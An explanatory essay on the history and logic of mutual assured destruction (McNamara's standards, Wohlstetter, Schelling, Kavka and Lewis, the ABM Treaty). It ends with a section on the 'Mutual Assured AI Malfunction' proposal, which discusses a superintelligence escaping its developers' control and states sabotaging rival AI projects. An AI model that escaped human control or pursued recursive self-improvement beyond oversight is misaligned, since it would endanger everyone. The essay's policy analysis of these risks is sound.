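# Mutual assured destruction: the paradox, and its use as a model for AI strategic stability

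## What was assured destruction, and how did it become American policy?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so that neither gains by attacking. It is also the doctrine that governments should preserve this condition. The doctrine grew out of American defence planning in the 1960s, when Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a rule for deciding how many nuclear weapons the United States should buy. He called his standard "assured destruction", meaning the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after a surprise attack. Donald Brennan, a critic of the doctrine, later added the word "mutual" and coined the acronym as an insult.

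Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will suffer too much harm or fail. Deterrence by punishment is the threat to inflict harm after the act, and deterrence by denial is the threat to make the act fail. Assured destruction is the purest form of deterrence by punishment. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the opponent, and a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing such an attack. Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's weapons, and countervalue targeting aims at its cities and industry.

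### Why owning bombs was not enough

In the late 1950s most Western commentators thought the two sides already deterred each other simply because both had hydrogen bombs. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that they were wrong. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in January 1959.

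Wohlstetter's best example came from an opponent, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten obsolete bombers with one hydrogen bomb each. Rovere assumed that all ten bombs would land. Wohlstetter assumed the bombers were spread over ten bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, and still put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

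He then listed six hurdles that stand between a force in peacetime and a completed retaliation:

1. The force must run for years at a bearable cost, without false alarms or accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack. One missile costing perhaps $16 million might wipe out an unprotected bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years.
3. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through, although the enemy may have jammed the radio links and destroyed the communication centres.
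4. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory. Most American bombers of the period needed aerial tankers or overseas bases to do so, and the bases lay close to Soviet weapons.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. With good blast shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters possibly more than a thousand.

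A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so the probabilities multiply. A force with a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles will destroy only about a third of its targets (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), even if the enemy does not concentrate on the weakest point. Making one hurdle easier to clear also tends to make another harder. Polaris, the new submarine-launched missile, was very hard to find and therefore likely to survive an attack, but orders might not reach the submarine, and the missile was too small to carry many decoys or a large warhead.

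The central question became how much of the force would survive an attack, because adding more bombers could not make up for their vulnerability. Wohlstetter estimated that, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would have an advantage of at least ten to one in trading missiles for bomber squadrons. Buying more bombers of the same kind would therefore only put the defender further behind.

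Wohlstetter used the same reasoning to explain what strategists call strategic stability, a situation in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. If each side can destroy the other's weapons by shooting first, he wrote, the situation resembles a gun duel in a Western, where waiting is the most dangerous choice. Neither side has to hurry if both forces can survive an attack. But protecting bombers by keeping them dispersed and on alert raises the risk of an accident. Wohlstetter therefore favoured the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a further order to go on.

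Wohlstetter's concepts held up better than his forecast. He warned that at some points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. Yet the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) lists 854 American intercontinental missiles and 224 Soviet ones for mid-1965. In it, McNamara told the President that more than half of American strategic forces would survive even if the Soviets fired every available missile at them in 1970. This was partly because the government had by then put its missiles in hardened silos and submarines, roughly as Wohlstetter had asked.

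### From "no cities" to assured destruction

McNamara adopted assured destruction only after favoring a different strategy. In 1961, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, he rejected both a "minimum deterrence" force, because deterrence might fail, and a force capable of a full first strike. He described the middle course he wanted in his 1962 "No Cities" speech at the University of Michigan. The main aim in a nuclear war, he said, was "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society if driven to it, and this reserve would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities.

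Under this strategy, the United States would attack Soviet military forces while holding Soviet cities hostage. It depended on Soviet restraint in the middle of a nuclear war, and it set no limit on spending, since every new Soviet silo was another target for which the Air Force could request missiles. It could also look like preparation for a first strike, because attacking a silo is useful only before its missile has been launched.

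By the autumn of 1963 McNamara had changed his argument. His planners now assumed that by 1969 the Soviets would have too many missiles in silos and submarines for any American programme to stop. Even with 1,950 Minutemen, the main American land-based missile, and $80 billion of defences, the United States would suffer 30 million casualties. McNamara therefore gave priority to retaliation, which the United States could reliably carry out. Damage limitation, which meant using defences or attacks on enemy weapons to reduce the harm an enemy could do, became a secondary goal.

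Those figures appear in a sceptical commentary that Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in October 1963. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published it. Kaysen noticed that the justification for the missile force changed every year while its planned size changed little. McNamara had justified the force by counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. Over those years the planned total of land- and sea-based missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972. Kaysen suspected that the figure was the lowest the armed services would accept, and he predicted that if anyone attacked the reasoning, the Pentagon would find another justification for the same figure.

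This is damaging if assured destruction was a theory from which the force was derived, but less so if it was a tool for refusing further requests, and there is good evidence that McNamara used it that way. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an interview in which William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

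### How much destruction was enough?

The standard is usually stated as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry, but the figures varied between documents. Kermit Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), gave McNamara's test as 150 cities, 30 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara wrote of 25 percent of the population, some 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industry. In 1965 he told the President that they "cannot and need not state with precision" what level of destruction would deter, and costed the programme on a benchmark of 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on Soviet cities. Some of the variation in the industrial figure may come from the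 Pentagon's adoption in 1965 of a new index of Soviet industry, which gave lower damage for the same attack.

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published the calculation behind the standard in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives its main results. Enthoven and Smith counted only warheads equivalent to one megaton that would survive a Soviet first strike, clear all of Wohlstetter's hurdles and reach their targets. One hundred would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry.

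The second hundred warheads therefore add 6 percentage points to the share of the population killed and 13 to the share of industry destroyed, compared with 15 and 59 for the first hundred. McNamara told Congress publicly in 1968 that 400 warheads would kill 30 percent of the population and destroy 76 percent of industry, so doubling the attack from 200 adds only four points of industrial damage. Soviet factories were concentrated in a limited number of large cities, and once those were destroyed, extra warheads would fall on smaller and smaller places.

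The population figure set the requirement at somewhere between 200 and 400 delivered warheads, since fewer than a hundred warheads would satisfy the industrial half of the standard.

McNamara set a ceiling on American forces at the point where more weapons would add little destruction. Gordon, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, applied this reasoning to the Minuteman missile. He pointed out that if American forces performed as expected in 1969, they would kill 50 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 57 percent of industry without any Minutemen, well above the standard. Increasing the number of Minutemen from 950 to 1,400 would raise deaths only from 69 to 72 percent of the population. The missiles mattered only under pessimistic assumptions, and even then 950 of them came within a percentage point of the goal. Kaysen had made a sharper objection, that the pessimistic case assumed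 six separate things would all go wrong. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all six together was one in 64.

The ceiling held for missiles but not for warheads. The Minuteman force stopped at 1,000 after McNamara concluded that he could give up 200 of the 1,200 he had planned. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara* discusses this reduction. For the five fiscal years from 1967, the services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. But in 1966 he proposed fitting Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, and 400 of the Minutemen with multiple warheads that could each strike a different target (MIRVs), as insurance against Soviet missile defences. The existing force was already far larger than his own standard required. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Nuclear Power* reported that he told senators in January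 1967 that retaliation could kill at least 120 million Russians, around twice the number in the standard.

The curve shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but none of this arithmetic shows how much damage would deter a Soviet leader. Threatening 10 percent of the population might have been enough, and even 40 percent might have failed. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged this, calling the standard a judgment that the Secretary had made and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. A critic writing for Brookings (2012) complained that the standard had only "apparent mathematical precision" as an answer to how much is enough.

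Wohlstetter had already given a reason to doubt that any fixed level of threatened destruction would always deter. Deterrence, he wrote, is "a matter of comparative risks". The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. A government that expected a revolt across its empire, or an American attack, might accept losses that it would never risk in calmer times. McNamara's standard can be read as an attempt to get around this problem with a safety margin, by choosing a level so high that no crisis could make it look acceptable. This is reasonable under uncertainty, but it means the standard did not measure how much destruction deterrence required.

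### What the war plans kept

The Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, not where the Air Force and Navy should aim them. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war, set the targets, which throughout the decade included Soviet missile sites, bomber bases and other military installations as well as cities.

The 1963 Pentagon analysis that Kaysen reviewed was the first to rest on assured destruction, yet more than four in five of the targets its recommended force could strike were military. The force could strike 215 urban and industrial targets in retaliation, as well as 649 "high urgency" targets, such as missile launchers and bomber bases, and 367 other military targets. McNamara was open about this in his classified memoranda. In 1964 he assigned only part of the missiles and bombers to assured destruction and counted the rest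 as damage-limiting forces, meant to hit Soviet weapons before launch.

McNamara also did not privately treat Soviet retaliation as something to preserve. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of 1966, he considered a case in which the Soviets spent heavily on large multiple-warhead missiles and on defences. He calculated that a cautious Soviet planner would then have to expect an American pre-emptive strike to leave the Soviet Union able to kill less than 10 percent of Americans. He presented this as an advantage because it would force the Soviets to spend money on protecting their missiles. He also wrote in the memorandum that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a possible first-strike threat, and American targeting gave the Soviets grounds for that view.

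### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The "mutual" part of mutual assured destruction came out of an argument over missile defence. By the mid-1960s the US Army was developing Nike-X, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy it. According to the Office of the Historian, they argued that saving some lives and protecting some of the retaliatory force would justify the expense. McNamara replied that the Soviets would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, leaving the United States poorer and no safer.

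His 1965 memorandum quantified this by comparing several programmes for 1975, first against the Soviet forces that American intelligence roughly expected, then against a Soviet Union that had responded with more missiles, decoys and defences. The costs below combine assured destruction and damage limitation.

| American programme | Total cost, 1966–75 | American deaths in a Soviet first strike |
|---|---|---|
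| Existing civil defence only | $18.2 billion | 130–135 million |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $20.4 billion | 110–115 million |
| Nike-X at 20 cities | $44.9 billion | 80–95 million |
| Nike-X at 47 cities | $52.5 billion | 50–80 million |
| Nike-X at 20 cities, after a Soviet response | $53.3 billion | 105–110 million |
| Nike-X at 47 cities, after a Soviet response | $60.8 billion | 75–100 million |

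With the larger system, the United States spends $8 billion more and loses some 20 million more lives once the Soviets respond, and much of the gain from the smaller system disappears. Fallout shelters come out as by far the cheapest way to save people, but Congress refused to fund even a $10 million experiment with shelters in new buildings.

McNamara's case was weakest on cost. In 1964 and 1965 he wrote that the Soviets could cancel an American defence for substantially less than it cost to build, but his 1966 figures do not support this. They put the smaller defence programme at about $10 billion and the larger at about $20 billion, with the Soviet response to each costing about the same as the programme itself. On those figures, the defence would fail only if the Soviets were willing to match it dollar for dollar. McNamara was sure they would be, because he would have done the same in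 their place. His own multiple-warhead programme was largely a reaction to the defences the Soviets were building around Moscow.

In June 1967 McNamara and President Johnson put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told Kosygin that if the Soviets went on building missile defences, the Americans would have to build more missiles. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin was indignant and answered that defence was moral and offence immoral. His reply was understandable, since an interceptor kills nobody unless the other side attacks, and most people's first instinct is that a government should protect its citizens if it can. McNamara needed Kosygin to accept that missile defences around Moscow would threaten Americans, because they would weaken America's ability to retaliate and, combined with a Soviet first strike, might eliminate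 it.

McNamara made the case in public in San Francisco that September. He described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's preparations, including defensive ones, trigger preparations by the other, and he rejected a heavy missile defence against the Soviet Union. In the same speech he announced a light one, costing about $5 billion, with the stated purpose of stopping the small number of missiles that China might have in the 1970s. He warned that there would be pressure to expand it into a heavy one. The idea of a light system had been in his memoranda since at least 1965, and a thin defence against a weak opponent does not contradict his argument about a strong one. But the timing owed more to politics than to strategy. Congress and the Joint Chiefs were pressing for a deployment, and Johnson did not want to face an election the next year without a missile defence.

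Soviet views shifted over the next few years, and on 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow. Each country promised not to build a missile defence of its national territory, and so agreed to leave its population open to the other's missiles except around two permitted sites. One site could protect the capital and the other a field of land-based missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A protocol in 1974 cut this to a single site. The exception for missile fields follows Wohlstetter's logic closely, because defending missiles protects a country's ability to retaliate, whereas defending cities weakens the other side's.

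The treaty did not slow the buildup of offensive weapons the way the action-reaction argument had suggested it might. A five-year agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit multiple warheads. The Americans had bought theirs largely to get through Soviet defences, but kept them after the treaty restricted those defences to almost nothing. The Soviets began deploying their own multiple warheads a few years later.

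## How can safety rest on a threat that no one would have reason to carry out?

MAD poses two easily confused puzzles. One is why a government would want both countries to stay vulnerable to destruction. The other is why an attacker should expect retaliation that would save nobody. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, gave the best-known answer to each.

### Why vulnerability could make both sides safer

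In Wohlstetter's gun duel, each side may shoot only because it fears that the other is about to, and each may know that the other is afraid. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even between two rational governments that both understood the danger.

A simplified model shows why the answer depends on the weapons. Suppose that a state suffers harm *a* if it strikes first, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons, and harm *b* if it is struck first. It suffers no harm if it waits and no attack comes. If the state puts the chance of an attack at *p*, the expected harm from waiting is *p* × *b*, so the state does better to strike first when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

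If two states keep their missiles in the open, whichever fires first destroys most of the other's force. The attacker might then suffer 20 units of damage and the victim 100, so each state will strike once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 percent. If both move their missiles into silos and submarines, nearly all the weapons would survive a first strike. The attacker would then suffer 95 units of damage and the victim still 100, so neither state would gain by firing first unless it thought the chance of being attacked was above 95 percent.

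The gap between the two thresholds matters because small fears can grow. Suppose two governments with exposed missiles each see a 10 percent chance that the other will attack. Then a radar operator in one country reports something odd, and that country's estimate rises to 18 percent. If the other government learns of this, it has to add the chance that its rival will panic to its original estimate, and the total may pass 20 percent. In Schelling's fuller model, each side has an imperfect warning system and chooses how readily to act on an alarm. Acting more readily guards against a surprise attack but makes a war by mistake more likely, which gives the other side a reason to act more readily too.

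Each state's threshold depends on how well its enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, because the surviving weapons determine *a*. A government therefore has an interest in the missiles aimed at it being safe from attack. The same calculation illustrates McNamara's objection to defending cities. A defence could stop a larger share of a retaliation by the few surviving weapons than of a full attack. If it cut *a* from 95 to 40 but *b* only from 100 to 80, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

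By the same reasoning, reducing arsenals can make a disarming strike easier, contrary to ordinary intuitions about disarmament. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives an example in which a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below that level, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. If a treaty limited each side to 200 missiles, an attacker would have almost enough for a disarming strike, whereas at 800 each it would have a third of what it needed.

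Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had written on game theory, attacked this way of thinking in his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience*. He argued that nobody can put meaningful numbers on the value of a destroyed country or the probability of a war that has never happened. He also pointed out that in some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each choose rationally both end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. A strategist who assumes hostility will never look for that trust. The objection about numbers does little to weaken the argument above, because making retaliation more certain raises the threshold whatever the figures are. The objection about trust is harder to answer, because the model covers how to keep two frightened enemies from attacking each other but not how they might stop being enemies.

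### Why would anyone retaliate?

Secure weapons deter only if the enemy thinks someone might fire them. This credibility problem was worst where the United States had promised to protect allies. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, joked that President Kennedy could say "Ich bin ein Berliner" and mean it, but people would laugh if President Johnson claimed to be a Parisian.

Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and either might slip. The other then has to decide whether winning the argument is worth the risk. In the same way, a state in a crisis can put pressure on its opponent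 by making an unintended nuclear war more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert, without having to convince anyone that it would choose such a war.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can deter a challenger. Suppose the challenger wants a prize worth 10, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A risk of about 1 percent is enough to deter the challenger, because 1 percent of 1,000 is 10. The defender runs the same risk, so the outcome depends on how much each side values the prize. If keeping it is worth 50 to the defender, the defender can tolerate a risk of nearly 5 percent, and the challenger should back down first.

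Something like this may have happened on 25 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger put American forces on a higher state of alert to deter the Soviet Union from intervening. The alert did not commit the United States to a nuclear attack, but it made mistakes more likely and showed Moscow how seriously Washington took the matter. It is unclear whether the Soviets had meant to intervene.

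This arithmetic also helps explain how a threat to retaliate after an all-out attack can work even if it would probably not be carried out. An attacker with 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose will be deterred if it believes there is even a 1 percent chance that the survivors will fire back. But Schelling's method deters by creating real danger. Over twenty crises, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18 percent.

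### Intending what it would be wrong to do

A government that does not want to rely on chance could simply resolve to retaliate. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, showed how strange this resolution would be. He described what he called a Special Deterrent Situation, in which four things hold:

1. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens. A bluff would probably fail.
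2. The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The harm threatened is about as great as the harm prevented, or smaller.
4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka assumed that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that it carries only a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate passes this test because it will probably prevent the attack, in which case the defender will never have to act on it. So it can be right for the defender to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong.

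Most moral philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. On this view, if I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, I have done wrong even if he stays polite. Kavka replied that an intention normally matters only because it leads to an act, but that a deterrent intention affects other people whether or not the act follows, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises.

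He also concluded that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention, because he would know he had conclusive reasons not to carry it out. He would therefore have a duty to corrupt himself by trying to become someone who would take revenge. He might instead hand control to vengeful subordinates or an automatic machine. Conversely, a leader who was already vengeful enough to deter an attack might do wrong by reforming.

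David Gauthier, who wrote on rational choice and morality, tried to remove the conflict in 1984. As *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarises his argument, it is rational to form an intention if having it best serves a person's interests, and it is rational to act on an intention that was rational to form. On this view, a leader whose threat has failed acts rationally if he retaliates, even though he gains nothing, because he is following a policy that was rational to adopt.

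David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejected the last step. He argued that forming the intention to retaliate and carrying it out are separate acts on different days, and that one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Lewis also considered an objection on Gauthier's behalf, that nobody can implant an intention without also implanting a desire to fulfil it, so retaliating would satisfy a desire the person now had. He answered that it would satisfy that one desire at the expense of nearly everything else the person wanted.

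Lewis has the stronger argument. Gauthier's principle makes the rationality of an act depend on a benefit that is no longer available once deterrence has failed. Derek Parfit made a similar point by imagining a person who controls someone else by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. If the victim stops giving in, Gauthier seems committed to saying that it is rational to set off the bomb. Parfit was still trying to persuade him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), although Gauthier had by then changed his position. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) departed from the 1984 paper, and MacIntosh reports that the new theory supported keeping promises of cooperation but not carrying out failed threats. The difference is that someone who keeps a promise after the other side has cooperated is still better off than if he had never made it, while carrying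 out a failed threat leaves him worse off than if he had never threatened.

But if Lewis is right, an enemy can follow the same reasoning and conclude that a rational victim would not retaliate. Lewis thought that real governments escape this problem because they never know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not which way the fallout was blowing, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether he still had a country to protect. A counterattack might destroy unfired enemy weapons, persuade the enemy to stop, or achieve nothing. Lewis thought that intending to retaliate only if it seemed right at the time would be perfectly moral, and that it would provide "deterrence galore" because any nuclear counterattack would be dreadful.

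This works, but it gives up the assured destruction that the doctrine calls for. Lewis wrote that "we don't need 'assured destruction'", and he could justify only counterattacks with some military or political use. Kavka and Anthony Kenny, another philosopher, objected that a threat of pure revenge must still lie behind the others, to stop the enemy from escalating to an all-out attack on cities. Lewis replied that nobody under such an attack could recognise it as one. His argument also assumes that the enemy is easy to deter. He was confident that Soviet leaders were, but that is a judgment about particular people and does not follow from the philosophy.

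### Did governments have to accept it?

Donald Brennan, a colleague of Kahn's at the Hudson Institute, thought it was a mistake to treat mutual vulnerability as a goal. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* dates his acronym, MAD, to a 1969 *New York Times* article, but the article in which he set out the joke, "Strategic Alternatives", ran there in May 1971.

He also made a serious case against the doctrine. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes his comparison of it to a system in which each superpower lets the other plant nuclear mines under its cities. He argued that citizens would revolt at this because they expect their government to defend them. He also thought it wrong to set up a permanent system that would kill millions of innocent people if it ever failed. If the United States had to accept such a system for a time, he said, the country should look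 for "ways out of it, not ways to enshrine it".

Brennan favoured missile defence as the way out. In 1969 he cited Pentagon estimates that spending $10 to $20 billion on it could cut American deaths in some possible wars from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, answered that no real leader would see much comfort in this, because even ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". The two men were partly answering different questions. Bundy was asking what would stop a leader from starting a war, and ten bombs may do that as well as a hundred. But Brennan wanted to know how many people would survive if a leader started one anyway, and a hundred bombs would kill far more people than ten.

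Brennan's figures assumed that the Soviets would not build more missiles to overcome the defence, as McNamara expected them to. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (1972), by the same three authors, disputes McNamara's prediction. The Soviets had not improved their bombers much when the United States strengthened its air defences in the 1950s, and they might respond to missile defences by building their own. There was also little sign that Soviet strategists had ever accepted the American theory, although the doctrine depended on both sides reacting according to it. The ABM Treaty, which Moscow signed two months later, weakened this objection, but a government can agree to limit defences for reasons of cost or competition without accepting the theory.

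Wohlstetter, whose work on vulnerable bombers did much to start the argument, never supported MAD either. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) had already criticised "minimum" deterrence. In 1969 he publicly supported a defence of American missile silos, and in the 1980s he attacked the idea that safety required a threat to slaughter civilians. He thought such a threat was immoral and hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite the destruction of American cities. In his view, more accurate weapons would let a president threaten Soviet forces while sparing most of the population.

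Weapons accurate enough to hit missiles in retaliation can also hit them in a first strike, which brings back the problem of reciprocal fear by giving the enemy a reason to fire early. Boylan and his co-authors conceded that there was "some validity" to this, but replied that a government does not fire missiles merely because it might otherwise lose them. Schelling's model supports both points, because losing missiles matters only if it makes being struck first much worse than striking first, and that depends on how much of each force would survive.

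Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued that leaders had no choice about mutual vulnerability once both sides had large forces that could survive an attack. A president could target Soviet missile silos, buy defences and plan for victory, but the Soviet Union would still be able to destroy the United States. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had made the same argument against Fred Iklé, a critic of the doctrine, in an exchange summarised in the Congressional Record. Panofsky thought it futile to call for alternatives when neither technology nor strategy could change the "mutual hostage relationship".

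If Jervis was right, Brennan's moral complaint was about a vulnerability that no policy could remove. A government might still do wrong by planning to kill civilians, but no other plan could make its own people safe.

### Were the retaliatory forces really secure?

Jervis's argument depends on the assumption that the forces would have survived an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged that assumption in "The End of MAD?" (*International Security*, 2006). They modelled an American surprise attack on Russia, whose forces had shrunk and decayed since the Cold War, and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. In later work they argued that better sensors and greater accuracy were making nuclear weapons everywhere harder to hide and protect.

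Brendan Green and Austin Long extended the challenge to the Cold War itself. They found that the United States had put great effort into tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, with more success than outsiders realised. They also found evidence that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s worried about whether their forces could retaliate. Those leaders may have been much less sure than Jervis that mutual assured destruction was inescapable.

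Even so, a first strike may not have been a sensible gamble. Lieber and Press assumed a surprise attack, with most Russian submarines in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons. In a crisis, Russia would probably have dispersed them. And by the arithmetic above, an attacker who would gain 10 from success and lose 1,000 from failure should hold back even if it is 98 percent sure of success.

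The findings are more troubling from the point of view of the country that might be attacked. Its leaders may put forces on a hair trigger or give local commanders authority to fire if they think their weapons are likely enough to be destroyed, even if they aren't sure. Doubts about whether the weapons would survive could therefore make the weaker side dangerous even when those doubts are too small to tempt the stronger side to attack.

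### Could nuclear stability make smaller wars more likely?

Even perfectly secure nuclear forces might not prevent conflict below the nuclear level. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to fight a conventional one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and others came to call it the stability-instability paradox.

The paradox conflicts with Schelling's other idea, that a crisis is dangerous because it might get out of control. A real risk of escalation should discourage small wars too, and without that risk nuclear weapons do nothing to prevent them. A state therefore cannot be completely safe from nuclear war and also rely on nuclear weapons as a strong deterrent to small wars.

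The Kargil war of 1999 shows both effects. Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after the two countries tested nuclear weapons, perhaps because Pakistan's generals thought India would not dare respond with a full-scale war. India fought to recover the ground but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. Nuclear weapons may have encouraged the incursion and then kept the war small. The war is an imperfect test of the theory, which assumes large, protected nuclear forces that neither country had.

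### What does the absence of nuclear war show?

The American Prospect (1994) describes the orthodox view that a series of American nuclear doctrines, ending with MAD, deterred Soviet aggression almost seamlessly. The obvious evidence for this view is that no nuclear war has happened, but that evidence is weaker than it seems.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since the mid-1960s, when both superpowers were acquiring secure forces. At 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 60 years was less than 5 percent, so the absence of one is strong evidence against a rate that high. The chance of avoiding it was 55 percent at 1 percent a year and 94 percent at 0.1 percent a year. The absence of war is only weak evidence for choosing between these two lower rates, yet the chance of war over the following century is 63 percent at the higher one and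 10 percent at the lower.

The fact that peace lasted does not by itself show why it lasted. The political scientist John Mueller argued in the 1980s that even without nuclear weapons, the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they already had would have prevented another major war. The United States also targeted Soviet weapons throughout the Cold War, so the record cannot show that threatening cities alone would have been enough.

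A count of peaceful years leaves out the near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, whose captain could not tell whether war had begun. One crew member later said the captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down. In November 1979, a training scenario showing a massive Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm.

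These cases can support either side. Petrov doubted the warning partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and such reasoning makes deterrence stable. A government that can retaliate after an attack also has time to check whether a warning is real. But the captain of B-59 was out of contact with Moscow and had a weapon he might soon lose, which is the situation Schelling feared. His country's missiles at home did nothing to make him wait.

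## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction take from nuclear deterrence, and what does it change?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence for artificial intelligence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after MAD. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. The proposal mainly concerns projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

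### From fear of a rival to deterrence

The argument starts from what a state should fear if a rival builds a superintelligence first. If the rival keeps control, it gains a huge number of tireless weapons scientists. In a podcast interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 first-rate ones, each working at 100 times human speed (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). They might find a way to track submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that worked, and so take away other countries' second-strike capability.

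If the rival loses control, the superintelligence endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. A government therefore feels threatened whether it expects the rival to keep control or lose it, and is very hard to reassure. The rival's promise to use the system peacefully is worthless if nobody can control the system, but any proof that the rival can control it also shows that it would be a more effective weapon.

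The argument's next step is that rivals could disable a threatening AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and slow the project down. States therefore have both a motive and the means to disable such a project, and a government that expects this should decide not to start one.

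Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack that disables or degrades a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank the options by severity on an escalation ladder, an idea Herman Kahn made famous in the 1960s. The ladder starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacentres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Their main example of a red line, a threshold that would trigger a response if crossed, is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

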